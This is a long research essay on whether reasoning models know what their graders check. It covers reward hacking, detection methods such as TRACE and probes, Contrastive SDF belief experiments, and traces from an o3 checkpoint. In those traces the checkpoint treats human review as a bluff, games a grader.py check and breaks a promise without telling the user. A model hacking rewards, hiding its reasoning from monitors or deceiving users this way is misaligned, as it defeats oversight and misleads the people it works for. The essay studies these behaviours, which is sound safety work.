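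The 10% from Mythos Preview is a share of the tokens in a single episode, whereas the measurements for Mythos 5 count whole episodes. If 10% of an episode's tokens have grading-related descriptions, a random sample of 50 tokens would almost certainly include at least one of them, and the episode would count as a single positive case in the Mythos 5 measurements.

Even within the Mythos 5 card, the figures for grader awareness and evaluation awareness aren't interchangeable. For evaluation awareness, Anthropic sampled 300 tokens from each transcript and reported the percentage of those tokens that showed it. For grader awareness, it sampled 50 tokens and classified the episode as a whole.

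The safest comparisons are those within the Mythos 5 study that use the same method throughout, such as high-risk against low-risk environments or early against late snapshots, because an error that affects both sides equally matters less. Comparing nominal with exploitative awareness is somewhat less safe, since the judge has to decide what the model intended from a few short and partly unreliable descriptions.

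## Reward hacking without any remark about the grader

Suppose a model submits the table of the first five primes, and its trace is an ordinary discussion of divisors that never mentions the tests. The submission is a hack, but the trace doesn't reveal why the model made it. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model has a habit that earns reward. Training made such tables more likely because they passed, and the model doesn't represent a grader at all.
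- The model represents the grader and what it checks, but doesn't write about it.
- The model used to write about the grader, and training pressure removed the remark.

These can also combine. If training removed a remark about the grader, the model may still be aware that the grader won't check its work, or it may have started hacking out of habit.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could test for a habit by leaving the five visible tests as they are but telling the model that a reviewer will also try numbers up to 10,000. A model that submits tables out of habit would probably continue, while one that tracks what the grader checks should stop. But as with METR's questions to o3, the notice might itself prompt the model to think about the grader.

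Activations could help identify awareness of the grader that a model leaves unstated. Finding a representation of the grader at the point where the model chooses the table would be suggestive. The evidence would be much stronger if suppressing that representation stopped the model from choosing the table. Anthropic's steering experiment on Mythos 5 came close to this test, but the steering mainly changed how the model presented its work.

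To find out whether training removed remarks about the grader, researchers need to compare the model with others, such as earlier checkpoints or a copy trained without pressure against those remarks. If all the models hack but only the comparison models mention the grader, the pressure probably removed the remarks.

When a trace doesn't mention a thought, that trace alone rarely shows whether the model had it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, includes two traces from an impossible coding task in which the model got the tests to pass anyway. In one, the model describes its method as "arguably cheating", while in the other it doesn't mention cheating and tells the user that it has implemented the fix. The actions are similar, so a reader of the second trace can tell that the model hacked, but not whether it had the same thought and left it out.

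In some of their tests, Guan and colleagues run a model many times with and without a particular piece of information in the prompt. If the model's behaviour changes, the information caused the change, and a monitor has to find signs of this influence in the trace. The method can show how often an influence goes unmentioned, but it can't classify every run. In one example, the researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced cybersecurity knowledge. The model gave a wrong answer without commenting on the warning. It may have failed on purpose or just not known the answer.

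The researchers also asked models follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning the models wrote in reply. This improved detection substantially in many of their environments, which suggests that questioning can sometimes bring out reasoning a model had left unstated. But a model that explains its table only when asked may be working out a reason afterwards.

### Measuring how early a trace earns its reward

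Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacks that models don't mention in their reasoning traces in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), Chen's team found that models trained by reinforcement learning can exploit subtle cues in their input while still writing plausible traces.

Wang and colleagues developed a way to detect such hacks that doesn't depend on the model admitting them in its trace. They reasoned that exploiting a weakness usually takes less work than solving the problem, so a model with a shortcut should be able to earn the reward long before it finishes its written reasoning.

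Their method, TRACE, cuts a finished trace at several points and forces the model to answer immediately at each one. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers sampled five answers per cut and calculated the average reward. If R(p) is the average reward after a fraction p of the trace, the TRACE score is the area under the curve,

TRACE = ∫₀¹ R(p) dp.

Suppose a model's average reward after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its trace is 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1. Its score is 0.95 if we join the points with straight lines. A model that does need its reasoning might have rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, which gives a score of about 0.33. TRACE flags a response if its score is higher than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

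To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained models from the Qwen2.5 family on tasks with deliberate weaknesses. In one version of the mathematics tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In the programming tasks, either the prompt contained a solution or the grader passed any program containing a certain common keyword.

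To label hacks, the researchers either replaced the answer in the prompt with a wrong one or rechecked the response with a sound grader. They counted a response as a hack if it then failed.

They compared TRACE with a larger Qwen model that read the traces, using F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that get flagged. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. For a small model trained with answers in its prompts, the results were:

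| Task | TRACE | Monitor reading the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Near 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Programming | About 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

Even the monitor's 0.7 is weak evidence that the models disclosed much, because Wang and colleagues found that the monitor relied mostly on logical errors in the reasoning. For example, a trace might contain a mistake partway through and still end with the answer from the prompt. A reader can infer from this that the model used the hint, although the trace doesn't mention it.

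The programming result is more striking because the monitor caught very few hacks even though the prompt told the model not to cheat, and to say so if it did use the solution. The reward depended on whether the code passed, so training did not favour obeying these instructions over ignoring them.

### What TRACE can't distinguish

A high TRACE score shows that the model could have earned the reward early, but not that it was thinking about a grader. For example, the models couldn't read the code of the grader that accepted negative numbers, and could find the weakness only through the rewards they received. In one trace, the model works out how many ways it can arrange some books and then puts a minus sign in front of its answer, although a count can't be negative.

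The simplest explanation is that the model learned a habit. Some early answers happened to be negative and passed, so the update made minus signs more likely. A model can learn this without representing "the grader accepts any negative number". But it could also have formed that belief during training, and its TRACE score would be high in either case.

How much work a hack needs also affects whether the model writes about it. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the hint with a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. Models took longer to learn to exploit these hints, and the monitor caught the exploit more easily because the models had to do the calculation in the trace. Models may therefore be least likely to mention the simplest hacks. If so, traces that discuss a weakness at length overrepresent complicated hacks.

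TRACE also depends on the task needing written reasoning. A capable model could write a correct prime-number function without any, and its honest work would then get a high TRACE score. The comparison with the untrained model is meant to account for easy tasks, but it becomes less sensitive if the untrained model already exploits hints in its prompt.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two small Qwen models, with GPT-4o as the monitor. TRACE again outperformed the monitor in nearly every setting. On mathematics problems with hidden answers, TRACE's F1 was 0.90 for one model and 0.85 for the other, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 for the monitor.

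They also tested grader awareness more directly by asking the model, at each point in the trace, whether its answer would pass the verifier and recording the probability it gave to "pass". If a model can predict that its shortcut will be accepted, it should assign a high probability early in the trace, and this should distinguish hacks from honest solutions.

It mostly didn't. Zhang and colleagues measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen honest solution. Guessing gives 0.5. For one of the models, the scores on tasks where training had taught it a shortcut were:

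| Weakness | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden in the prompt | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Grader that accepts certain wrong answers | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Measuring how often the model's early answers agreed worked much better, with scores between 0.72 and 0.94 on the same tasks. The model settled on its shortcut answers early but didn't report that they would pass. This fits a habit better than unspoken awareness, but the evidence isn't strong, because small models may be poor at reporting what they represent, and a model could take "will this pass?" to mean "is this correct?". The score of 0.26 means that the model was usually more confident early on in its honest solutions than in its shortcuts.

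### Lists instead of rules

Helff and colleagues tested larger models on the train puzzles described earlier, giving each model 1,000 of them. GPT-5 listed trains instead of stating a rule in 4 answers, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano did so in 368. Several models that, as far as the researchers could tell, had not been trained with automatic checks gave no such answers.

The researchers then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. One copy's grader compared only the labels, while the other's used the renaming check. After about 250 steps, the first copy began to score much higher with its own grader than it would have with the stricter one. By step 500 the difference was about 3.5 points out of 10. For the second copy, the difference stayed near zero.

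This is good evidence that a grader's weakness can cause the behaviour, but much weaker evidence about whether the model's reasoning involves that weakness. The update would favour lists whether the reasoning included "the checker only compares labels" or the model had simply begun writing lists when it couldn't find a rule.

The lists also appeared mostly in hard puzzles, with 458 in the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 in the easier half. Helff and colleagues suggest that larger models deliberately fall back on lists when a puzzle is too difficult. That is possible, but a habit learned in training could produce the same pattern. A model that finds the rule gets the reward without a list, so training would reinforce lists mainly on puzzles where the model fails to find the rule.

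Some answers were lists written in the form of a rule. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign that training may encourage models to conceal what they do. But the instructions asked for a rule, so a model might write its list that way just to follow them. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their test whether a shortcut is explicit in a model's reasoning. Because Olmo is an open model, others could repeat the training run and search the traces from around step 250, when the lists began to earn reward, for remarks about labels.

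### Explanations that cite too many reasons

In most of these experiments, the grader checks an answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies graders that check a model's stated reasons instead. The researchers built a setting where they could calculate exactly which reasons were right.

The model receives an access policy, a request and the decision to allow or block the request, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and whether the message contains passwords. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out which features determine each decision. The exact score rewards an explanation for citing those features and penalises it for citing irrelevant ones.

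Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a weaker grader, which checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It didn't penalise irrelevant features, so an explanation that cited every feature always passed. By the end of training, the model scored 0.940 on the weak grader, but its exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Copies trained on the exact score averaged 0.871.

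The model learned to pad its explanations. In two runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6, although the explanations became slightly shorter. One explanation from the end of training cites eight features to justify blocking an email, but only three matter. The explanation reads like an ordinary security log and never mentions a grader.

We wouldn't expect these texts to mention the grader, because the prompt asked for an explanation of a decision and a comment on the scoring would be out of place. The texts are also the graded output, not private reasoning, so the lack of a remark is weaker evidence that the model was unaware of the grader than it would be in a reasoning trace.

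Still, the padding could plausibly be a habit. Explanations that cited one feature too many passed as easily as precise ones, and more often than those that left something out, so training could gradually increase the number of features cited without the model noticing that the grader ignored irrelevant ones. The padding also appeared in ten repeat runs with different software and a second model. In all ten, the exact score was lower than in the matching control, though by much less than in the original experiment.

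Another grader left more unchecked, but the model learned almost nothing from training with it. The grader checked only whether the explanation named the right decision and ignored the reasons. Nearly every explanation passed, so all the responses in a group usually got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect. A large gap in what a grader checks therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to exploit it, let alone know about it.

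### When training penalises the trace

The experiments so far base the reward only on the output, not on the trace. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI also penalised an agent when a monitor flagged its trace for hacking. The agent continued to hack, but the monitor's recall (the share of hacks it caught) fell to near zero.

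This is the clearest case of training pressure making a model stop mentioning its hacking, because it can be compared with a run that had no penalty. The penalty applied to anything the monitor flagged as evidence of hacking, so it would have discouraged "Let's hack" as well as remarks about what the tests covered. The result therefore doesn't show how many remarks about the grader's limits disappeared.

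It also leaves open what remained inside the model. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 replication, examined this in open models. The researchers rewarded the models for completing the task and for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. The models could solve one set of programming problems honestly, but on another task only hacking earned the reward. The models again learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to hack.

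The researchers then trained linear probes on activations from the models' reasoning. The probes still had high recall after the models had learned to get past the monitor, so the activations contained information related to the hack even though the text no longer revealed it.

A detector needs a low false-positive rate as well as high recall, since a probe that flagged every attempt would have perfect recall. A probe can also detect hacking without detecting awareness of the grader. In the prime example, it might respond to the model's plan to use a table, which could be present whether or not the model represents what the tests cover. The replication makes it less likely that penalised models hack without any internal sign of it, but it can't show that they are thinking about the grader.

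Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have the same effect so far. Guan and colleagues found that it did not materially reduce how much a monitor could learn from the traces of OpenAI's frontier models. Their tests did detect the deterioration when they deliberately put pressure on the traces during training. They also found that longer traces were generally easier to monitor, so a model that reasons briefly may leave out a remark because it writes less.

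A trace that doesn't mention the grader is therefore better evidence that training removed such remarks if the developer is known to have penalised traces. Without such penalties, it is more likely that the model hacked out of habit or was aware of the grader but didn't mention it. The readings from Mythos 5 suggest that this unspoken awareness occurs.

### Counting remarks and counting hacks

Traces that don't mention the grader complicate any estimate of how common grader awareness is. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) illustrates this with a code-repair task much like the prime example. It defines silent reward hacking as submitting a lookup table that passes the visible tests while the trace describes a genuine analysis of the bug. It measures how many solutions are lookup tables, and how many of those have lookup code in their reasoning too.

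The second rate measures how often models disclose their method, which is different from being aware of the grader. A model that drafted a table in its reasoning without mentioning the tests would count as open about its hack.

The number of remarks about the grader can differ widely from the number of hacks. Suppose a model attempts the prime-number task 1,000 times. It submits a table in 200 attempts, 150 of them out of habit and 50 because it recognises that the tests are limited. In another 30 attempts it recognises this but writes a sound function. If it mentions the limit in 30 of the 80 attempts where it is aware of it, there are 30 remarks and 200 hacks.

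The number of remarks underestimates how often the model is aware that the grader won't check its work, because the model often doesn't write down what it represents internally. Most of the hacks are habits, so the number of hacks is an overestimate. But that number leaves out the attempts in which the model noticed the weak tests and did the work properly, so it isn't a reliable upper limit. If there were 300 of those attempts instead of 30, it would be too low as well.

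Trends can mislead in the same way. If the developer penalised remarks about the tests, the number of remarks might fall from 30 to almost none even though the model was still aware of the limit in 80 attempts. If training strengthened the habit, the number of tables could double without the model learning anything more about its grader.

<!-- For the editor, not part of the section: I did not draw on the supplied copy of Baker et al. (S4), because I still see no answer to the earlier request to confirm its use. The section gives only the result named in your brief, with context from other sources. Chen et al. (2025) appears only through Wang et al.'s one-sentence account, so its design and figures are missing. -->

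## Whether the remarks show knowledge that guides action

Suppose a model working on the prime-number function writes "they only try small numbers" and then submits a table of the first five primes. We would naturally conclude that it knew the tests were thin and chose the table for that reason. This conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The sentence is about this grader, and isn't a stock phrase that the model might write on any coding task.
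2. The sentence tracks what the grader really misses. If someone added 9,409 to the tests, the model would stop writing it.
3. The belief affects the action. If the model came to believe that the tests included large numbers, it would stop submitting the table.

A trace can't establish these premises by itself, because it shows what the model wrote and did but not what it would have done under other conditions. To test them, researchers have to change the grader, the prompt or the model's beliefs and see whether the model behaves differently.

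### Following a hint instead of an instruction

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) describes a very small experiment of this kind. The model has to output a number, and the user's instruction conflicts with a stray hint in the prompt that odd numbers earn a reward. An odd answer means the model followed the hint, and the researchers call the share of such answers the gaming rate. Anthropic used a similar conflict to test its activation verbalizer.

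The researchers wanted a setting with no story that could be real or fake. In earlier tests, the o3 checkpoints had often correctly identified an alignment evaluation, reasoned about it at length and misbehaved anyway, so suspecting a test didn't seem to explain their behavior. A request for a number involves no such story, and it lets researchers change one phrase at a time.

One comparison covered an early checkpoint from the o3 run, a late checkpoint and the released model. The wording of the instructions greatly affected the gaming rate, but the late checkpoint consistently followed the hint more often than the other two.

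Over training, the model increasingly followed the hint when the reward field was labelled "score" or "grade", but it didn't follow the hint when the researchers renamed the field "cost", "loss" or "evaluation". The model therefore seems to respond, at least roughly, to what the label means, rather than obeying any conspicuous rule about numbers. The result for "evaluation" is a little puzzling, because an evaluation isn't something to minimise like a cost, and we might expect a model that tries to please any grader to follow that hint too.

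The researchers also encoded the hint in brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. The late checkpoint still decoded the whole message in its reasoning and followed it. A model that merely repeated stock phrases about graders would have no reason to do this. However, a coded message also looks like a puzzle meant to be solved, so the model might have given it more weight than an ordinary remark.

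These results support the premise that the model is reasoning about a particular reward, not just mentioning graders out of habit. They don't test whether the model can find a grader's gaps, because the hint specifies what to do.

### Audits and suspected bluffs

In the version of the experiment most relevant to checking, the researchers added a line to the prompt giving the percentage of responses that "must be checked for compliance with user instructions". The late checkpoint was somewhat sensitive to this percentage, but it would still follow the hint when an audit was almost certain.

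In another version, the prompt warned that a human would review the reasoning behind any response that violated the user's instructions. This didn't reduce the late checkpoint's gaming rate to zero either. When the model still gamed, it often concluded that the warning was a bluff. In one trace it wrote, "maybe they purposely disclaim but not actually review, due to huge dataset", and in another, "So they purposely mention to scare but there is no actual human review."

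The model had no evidence about the size of the dataset when it guessed that nobody could review so many responses, and one of these traces includes the words "We can't know". The guess was a sensible one about a limit on human oversight, but it was wrong in these cases, since the researchers did read the traces.

If a model followed the hint only because it expected no one to check, a credible audit rate of nearly 100% should stop it. The late checkpoint's behaviour is therefore evidence against that explanation. But it is not good evidence that the model ignored the audit, because the prompt stated the chance of an audit without stating a penalty for failing one.

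To see why this matters, let following the hint be worth 1 to the model and obeying the user 0. If the probability of an audit is q and failing one costs c, the expected value of following the hint is

1 − qc.

At q = 0.95, following the hint has a positive expected value unless c is greater than about 1.05. If an audit only cancelled the reward, c would be 1 and the expected value would be 0.05. A model could therefore believe the audit notice completely and still choose an odd number.

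A low c is plausible because the late checkpoint had not yet had any safety training. One of the researchers argues in the discussion of the experiment that the model had no need to avoid revealing its misbehaviour. The model could even reason that developers who caught it choosing the wrong number would not bother to retrain it heavily.

This makes the bluff traces hard to interpret. The model may have followed the hint because it believed no one would review the response, or it may have already favoured the hint and then found a reason to dismiss the warning. A comment in the discussion of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study describes a similar pattern in alignment tests, where the model goes through "incredible feats of mental gymnastics" to decide that the developers wanted a misaligned action. If the late checkpoint forms its beliefs about checking to suit an action it already prefers,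 changing those beliefs wouldn't change the action much.

Some evidence, however, suggests that expecting to be checked does have some influence on behaviour. In the sandbagging trace described earlier, the late checkpoint decided to obey an instruction after realising that an observer could see its tool call. This is a single example, but the partial sensitivity to audit rates also supports the conclusion.

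After safety training, the released o3 followed the hint less often. The researcher in the discussion suspects that this is because o3 took the task for an alignment evaluation, rather than because it cared less about the reward. When o3 doesn't exploit the hint, it writes explicitly and at length in its traces that this looks like an alignment evaluation. So o3 may still be acting on its view of what someone is checking, even though that view has changed. The researchers hadn't yet tested this by resampling the reasoning to see how the answers vary when those remarks are absent.

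### Changing a belief without stating it in the prompt

In the number experiment, the model could disbelieve what it read, which is a general problem with telling a model what its grader wants. In one trace, a model had to choose between the stated preferences of a grader and those of users. It chose the users' because it thought graders would really reward that. In another, the model called the grader's stated preference a trap. In both cases, the model would look loyal to the user or developer if we saw only its answer.

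Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, try to avoid this by changing the model's beliefs through training. They call the method contrastive synthetic document finetuning, or Contrastive SDF. One of their examples concerns two ways to build a list in Python, a one-line "comprehension" and an explicit for-loop. The choice is a matter of style, so the model has no strong reason to prefer either. The experiment then works as follows:

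1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer for-loops.
2. A language model turns each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model they are studying on these documents. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
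4. They give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each writes comprehensions.

The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, because a copy could otherwise imitate the models it had read about.

The two parties must want different things, because in preliminary experiments that gave only one party's preference, the models tended to assume that everyone else agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns only that the grader rewards comprehensions might use them because it thinks users want them too.

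Let f be the use of comprehensions and ¬f the use of for-loops. G stands for the grader and D for the opposing party, and R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. The grader gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points towards the grader's preference. If both used them in 70%, the gap would be zero, however strong the model's general tendency to use comprehensions. If the two rates were reversed, the gap would be −30 points, meaning the model followed the users' preference over the grader's.

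When averaging across tasks, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). This matters when a model nearly always uses a feature, because a small change in the rate can then reflect a large change in the odds. Rates of 99% and 95% differ by only 4 percentage points, but their log-odds differ by 1.65, more than the 1.25 difference between 70% and 40%.

### The grader gap across o3's training

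Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from the o3 run. Besides comprehensions, they used the choice between single and double quotation marks and the choice between two styles of error handling. The opposing parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which served as a control because there is little reason to expect it to influence a coding model. They also compared these parties with each other, which required 36 trained copies per checkpoint, or 144 in total.

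Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late checkpoint against all three opponents. The gaps in comparisons without the grader changed comparatively little. If the model had only become better at absorbing documents, or more obedient to authorities in general, those gaps should have grown too. Longer reasoning might have given later checkpoints more chances to remember the documents, but this couldn't adequately account for the rise.

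The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise. It was smaller and less certain on a coding task with an ethical dilemma and on longer programming exercises, where some comparisons showed a slight decrease. The model may seek reward less in those settings, or it may not have remembered the documents.

The second possibility is a limitation of the method. The researchers found that a trained copy could often state an implanted fact when asked but fail to use it during a task. A small gap may therefore mean that the model disregards what the grader rewards, or only that it didn't recall the implanted belief. Ordinary remarks about graders have the same limitation, since a model that can correctly answer "what do these tests miss?" may not recall the answer while writing code.

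Two further experiments concern honesty instead of style. In the promise task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can only complete the assignment by using it. The researchers trained one copy to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other to believe the reverse. The copies broke their promise at these rates:

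| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

This is strong evidence that what the late checkpoint believed about its grader affected what it did. However, the two honesty conditions swap the leadership's preference along with the grader's, so the 78 points measure how much more the grader mattered than the leadership, not the grader's influence alone. These checkpoints also came before safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Anthropic's steering experiment also supports the premise that a model's beliefs about its grader affect what it does, but the steering mainly affected how the model presented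 its work.

### Testing the method on models with known preferences

A positive gap might come from a quirk of the documents. To check this, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. If the method works, each version should show a gap in favour of the party it was trained to please.

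On short Python problems, all three did. The version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points for comprehensions. On the other three evaluations, however, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on average. The researchers think they had trained this version less successfully, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. Its gaps still moved towards users compared with the original, so the method detected the direction of the change but did not always show the intended party ahead.

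A later test used a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tasks by modifying the unit-test files. For comprehensions, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A hacking version of Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 before that training. Redwood had independently observed that the gpt-oss hacker learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more explicitly.

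A model that edits test files purely out of habit should have no particular reason to write comprehensions when it believes the grader likes them. The documents never mentioned the exploits that Redwood's models had learned, so the increase suggests that at least the gpt-oss model learned something broader about satisfying graders from hacking training.

But the researchers use this result both to test their method and as evidence that training a model to hack makes it seek reward, and it can't fully establish both. The large gaps would confirm the method if we already knew that these hackers sought reward, or would be evidence about the hackers if we already trusted the method. Redwood's observations help because they are independent of the measurement, though Højmark and colleagues describe the agreement between the two as only mild evidence.

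In the forum discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a co-author says that the method of using fake documents might also not work on more capable models, which could more easily notice that the information is false. A model that recognised the documents as an experiment could respond to them as the late checkpoint responded to the threat of review.

### Could the remarks be imitation or confusion?

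Models learn from a lot of text in which programmers complain about tests and students guess what will be on an exam, so a model could write "they only try small numbers" because programmers write such things. One reader of Højmark and colleagues' work suggests that even an instruction like "solve this correctly" might evoke exams and graders, and that reinforcement learning then strengthens the association.

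A remark that a model learned from programmers can still express a belief, since people also learn their remarks about exams from others. Contrastive SDF provides stronger evidence against the imitation objection because it measures actions. Imitating programmers' talk wouldn't explain why the late checkpoint keeps its promises under one set of beliefs and breaks them under the other. OpenAI also found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased in games as well as in other evaluations, so it isn't confined to settings where programmers would discuss unit tests.

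Researchers may also publish the most striking traces. Højmark and colleagues label theirs as cherry-picked, but they also report overall rates for evaluations designed to elicit reward-seeking. Two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model aimed its final action at the grader without writing any reasoning about one.

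Another objection is that the model is confused. A person asked for one kind of number and told that another would be rewarded might be unsure which to give. The Apollo and OpenAI researchers concede that any single trace can look like confusion, so they added a statement that exploiting the hint would be misaligned, then increasingly emphatic instructions not to do it. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint.

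This makes simple confusion less likely, but a more elaborate kind is still possible. A model that suspects a bluff may treat each new warning as part of the puzzle. The researchers see the experiment as measuring which interpretation the model favours and how this changes over training. They don't assume that the model takes every line of the prompt at face value.

### Are the tests and the word "metagaming" fair?

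Few users would put a line about rewards in a request for a number, and a model that reads one has good reason to think about rewards because the prompt raises the subject. The researchers chose an artificial prompt so that they could vary it precisely. Contrastive SDF answers much of the objection by leaving the preference out of the prompt, but it still relies mostly on short programming tasks and doesn't claim that its results apply to long projects.

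A critic who has read the released o3 transcripts closely objects on an online forum to the definition of metagaming itself. The critic argues that the definition assumes a boundary between a task's story and what lies outside it, but a model receives only text, and nothing in the text marks that boundary. The model has to work out what the writer wanted, which for many tasks includes how the writer will judge the answer. The critic concludes that researchers who call such reasoning "gaming" blame the model for failing to guess a boundary that existed only in their own minds.

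The critic's main example is a test question that shows the late checkpoint a passage and asks whether the passage is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The model reasons at length about who wrote the question and tries to remember which dataset it comes from. The critic finds this reasoning reasonable because the question is ambiguous and already asks about oversight.

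In reply, one of the study's authors agrees that the concept is loose and that the post should have explained this example better. They had included it to show how tangled the reasoning can be, not as a typical case or as proof of bad intentions. They had also written that metagaming isn't harmful in itself. As a clearer case, the author cites a capability test in which the model decides not to cheat because a monitor might be watching, although the task never mentioned one.

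This reply seems right about the clearer case. But the critic's point still matters for remarks about the limits of verification, because it would be misleading to call it "gaming" when a model notices that the tests cover little and then checks larger numbers itself.

The critic also distinguishes reflexes, which are much like the habits discussed earlier, from a flexible pursuit of reward that adapts to new information. In the critic's daily use, current models have irritating reflexes but rarely if ever cheat. The critic suspects models pursue reward mainly when a task looks like a graded exercise.

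The author replies that other users do see models hack fairly regularly in ordinary coding. Neither side's experience is a controlled measurement. On the central issue, they disagree less than the tone of the exchange suggests. The critic accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and cites Contrastive SDF as relevant evidence. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary by task type, so a model could show a large gap on short Python problems and almost none in conversation.

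### What a grader rewards and what it can't check

The beliefs in these experiments are mostly about what a grader rewards. A grader that rewards comprehensions could detect every comprehension, so a model could satisfy it without knowing of any weakness in the grader. In the prime-number example, the belief that "the grader rewards code that passes the tests" is of this kind, and a model could act on it by writing a correct function. The belief that "a table of the first five primes would pass" is instead about what the grader can't check.

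*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, draws a related distinction between metagaming and reward-seeking. A model can reason about oversight and then ignore what the grader prefers, or act against it. It can also seek reward without metagaming, if the task describes what earns a reward. So evidence of either one is not enough to show that a model knows its grader's limits.

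The honesty experiments come closest to showing such knowledge. Some of the documents describe agents that earn a reward by covertly violating a constraint. In one trace, the late checkpoint considered admitting that it couldn't finish the assignment, but reasoned, "The grader runs unit tests; they will fail; so the grader would mark fail." It then made a promise, broke it and didn't tell the user. The model made a specific claim about what the grader runs, and that claim clearly influenced its plan. But it never wrote that the grader couldn't detect the broken promise. It might have thought that the grader would notice and not care.

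Another checkpoint found a file called grader.py in its working environment and saw that the grader checked for a string-parsing pattern. The model added the pattern to its code, although it had nothing to do with the task. This looks more like knowledge of the grader's limits, since the plan works only if the grader can't distinguish useful code from irrelevant code. But the model learned this by reading the file, so the example doesn't show that it could have recognised the weakness without seeing the grader.

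These experiments give the least support to the premise that remarks track real gaps. The reward in the number prompt was only a hint, and the beliefs implanted by Contrastive SDF were deliberately false, so neither experiment measured how accurate the model's own beliefs were. Other results give little reason to assume they are accurate. Zhang and colleagues' small models mostly failed to predict early on that their shortcuts would pass, and o3's later checkpoints talked more about evaluations but were no better at recognising them.

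Researchers could adapt Contrastive SDF to study graders' limits directly. They might train one copy of a model on documents in which graders test short mathematical functions only on inputs below 12, and another on documents in which graders test the whole range. Both sets should state that users need the functions to work for every input, or the first copy might infer that large numbers don't matter. The researchers would then ask each copy for the prime-number function and compare how often each submits a table.

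If the rates were 20% and 4%, the 16-point difference would indicate that a belief about what the grader misses had affected the action. If both were 4%, the researchers would need to ask each copy what the grader tests, to find out whether it had learned the belief but not used it. In either case the researchers would have supplied the belief, so to find out whether a model forms accurate beliefs of this kind on its own, they would have to give it unfamiliar graders with known gaps and compare its predictions with what passes.

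## How common the awareness is

"Widespread" grader awareness could mean that many models from many developers show it, that it appears on many kinds of task, or that it appears in a large share of episodes. One of these can be true without the others. Suppose every developer's model speculates about hidden tests only when a coding task has no solution, and such tasks make up one in 10,000 requests. The awareness would then be widespread across developers but confined to one kind of task, and a typical user would never see it.

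### Deployed use

OpenAI searched a sample of recent conversations in which its staff used Codex, its coding agent, for work. It looked for metagaming and reviewed the flagged cases by hand, confirming it in about 0.01% of conversations. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, it confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns.

The second rate is a share of turns, so the gap between the two rates is probably larger than it looks. If each ChatGPT conversation had ten turns and each confirmed turn came from a different conversation, 0.03% of turns would be 0.3% of conversations. OpenAI also warns that the rates aren't comparable between models.

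The model did not show awareness that it was in deployment in any of the confirmed cases. A remark such as "hidden tests will run after I submit" is usually false in a conversation with a user, so these cases may reflect a habit from training more than knowledge of a real grader. A remark that nobody is reading can also be false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor for misaligned behaviour now covers all tool use by Astra, the company's flagship model, both inside and outside the company.

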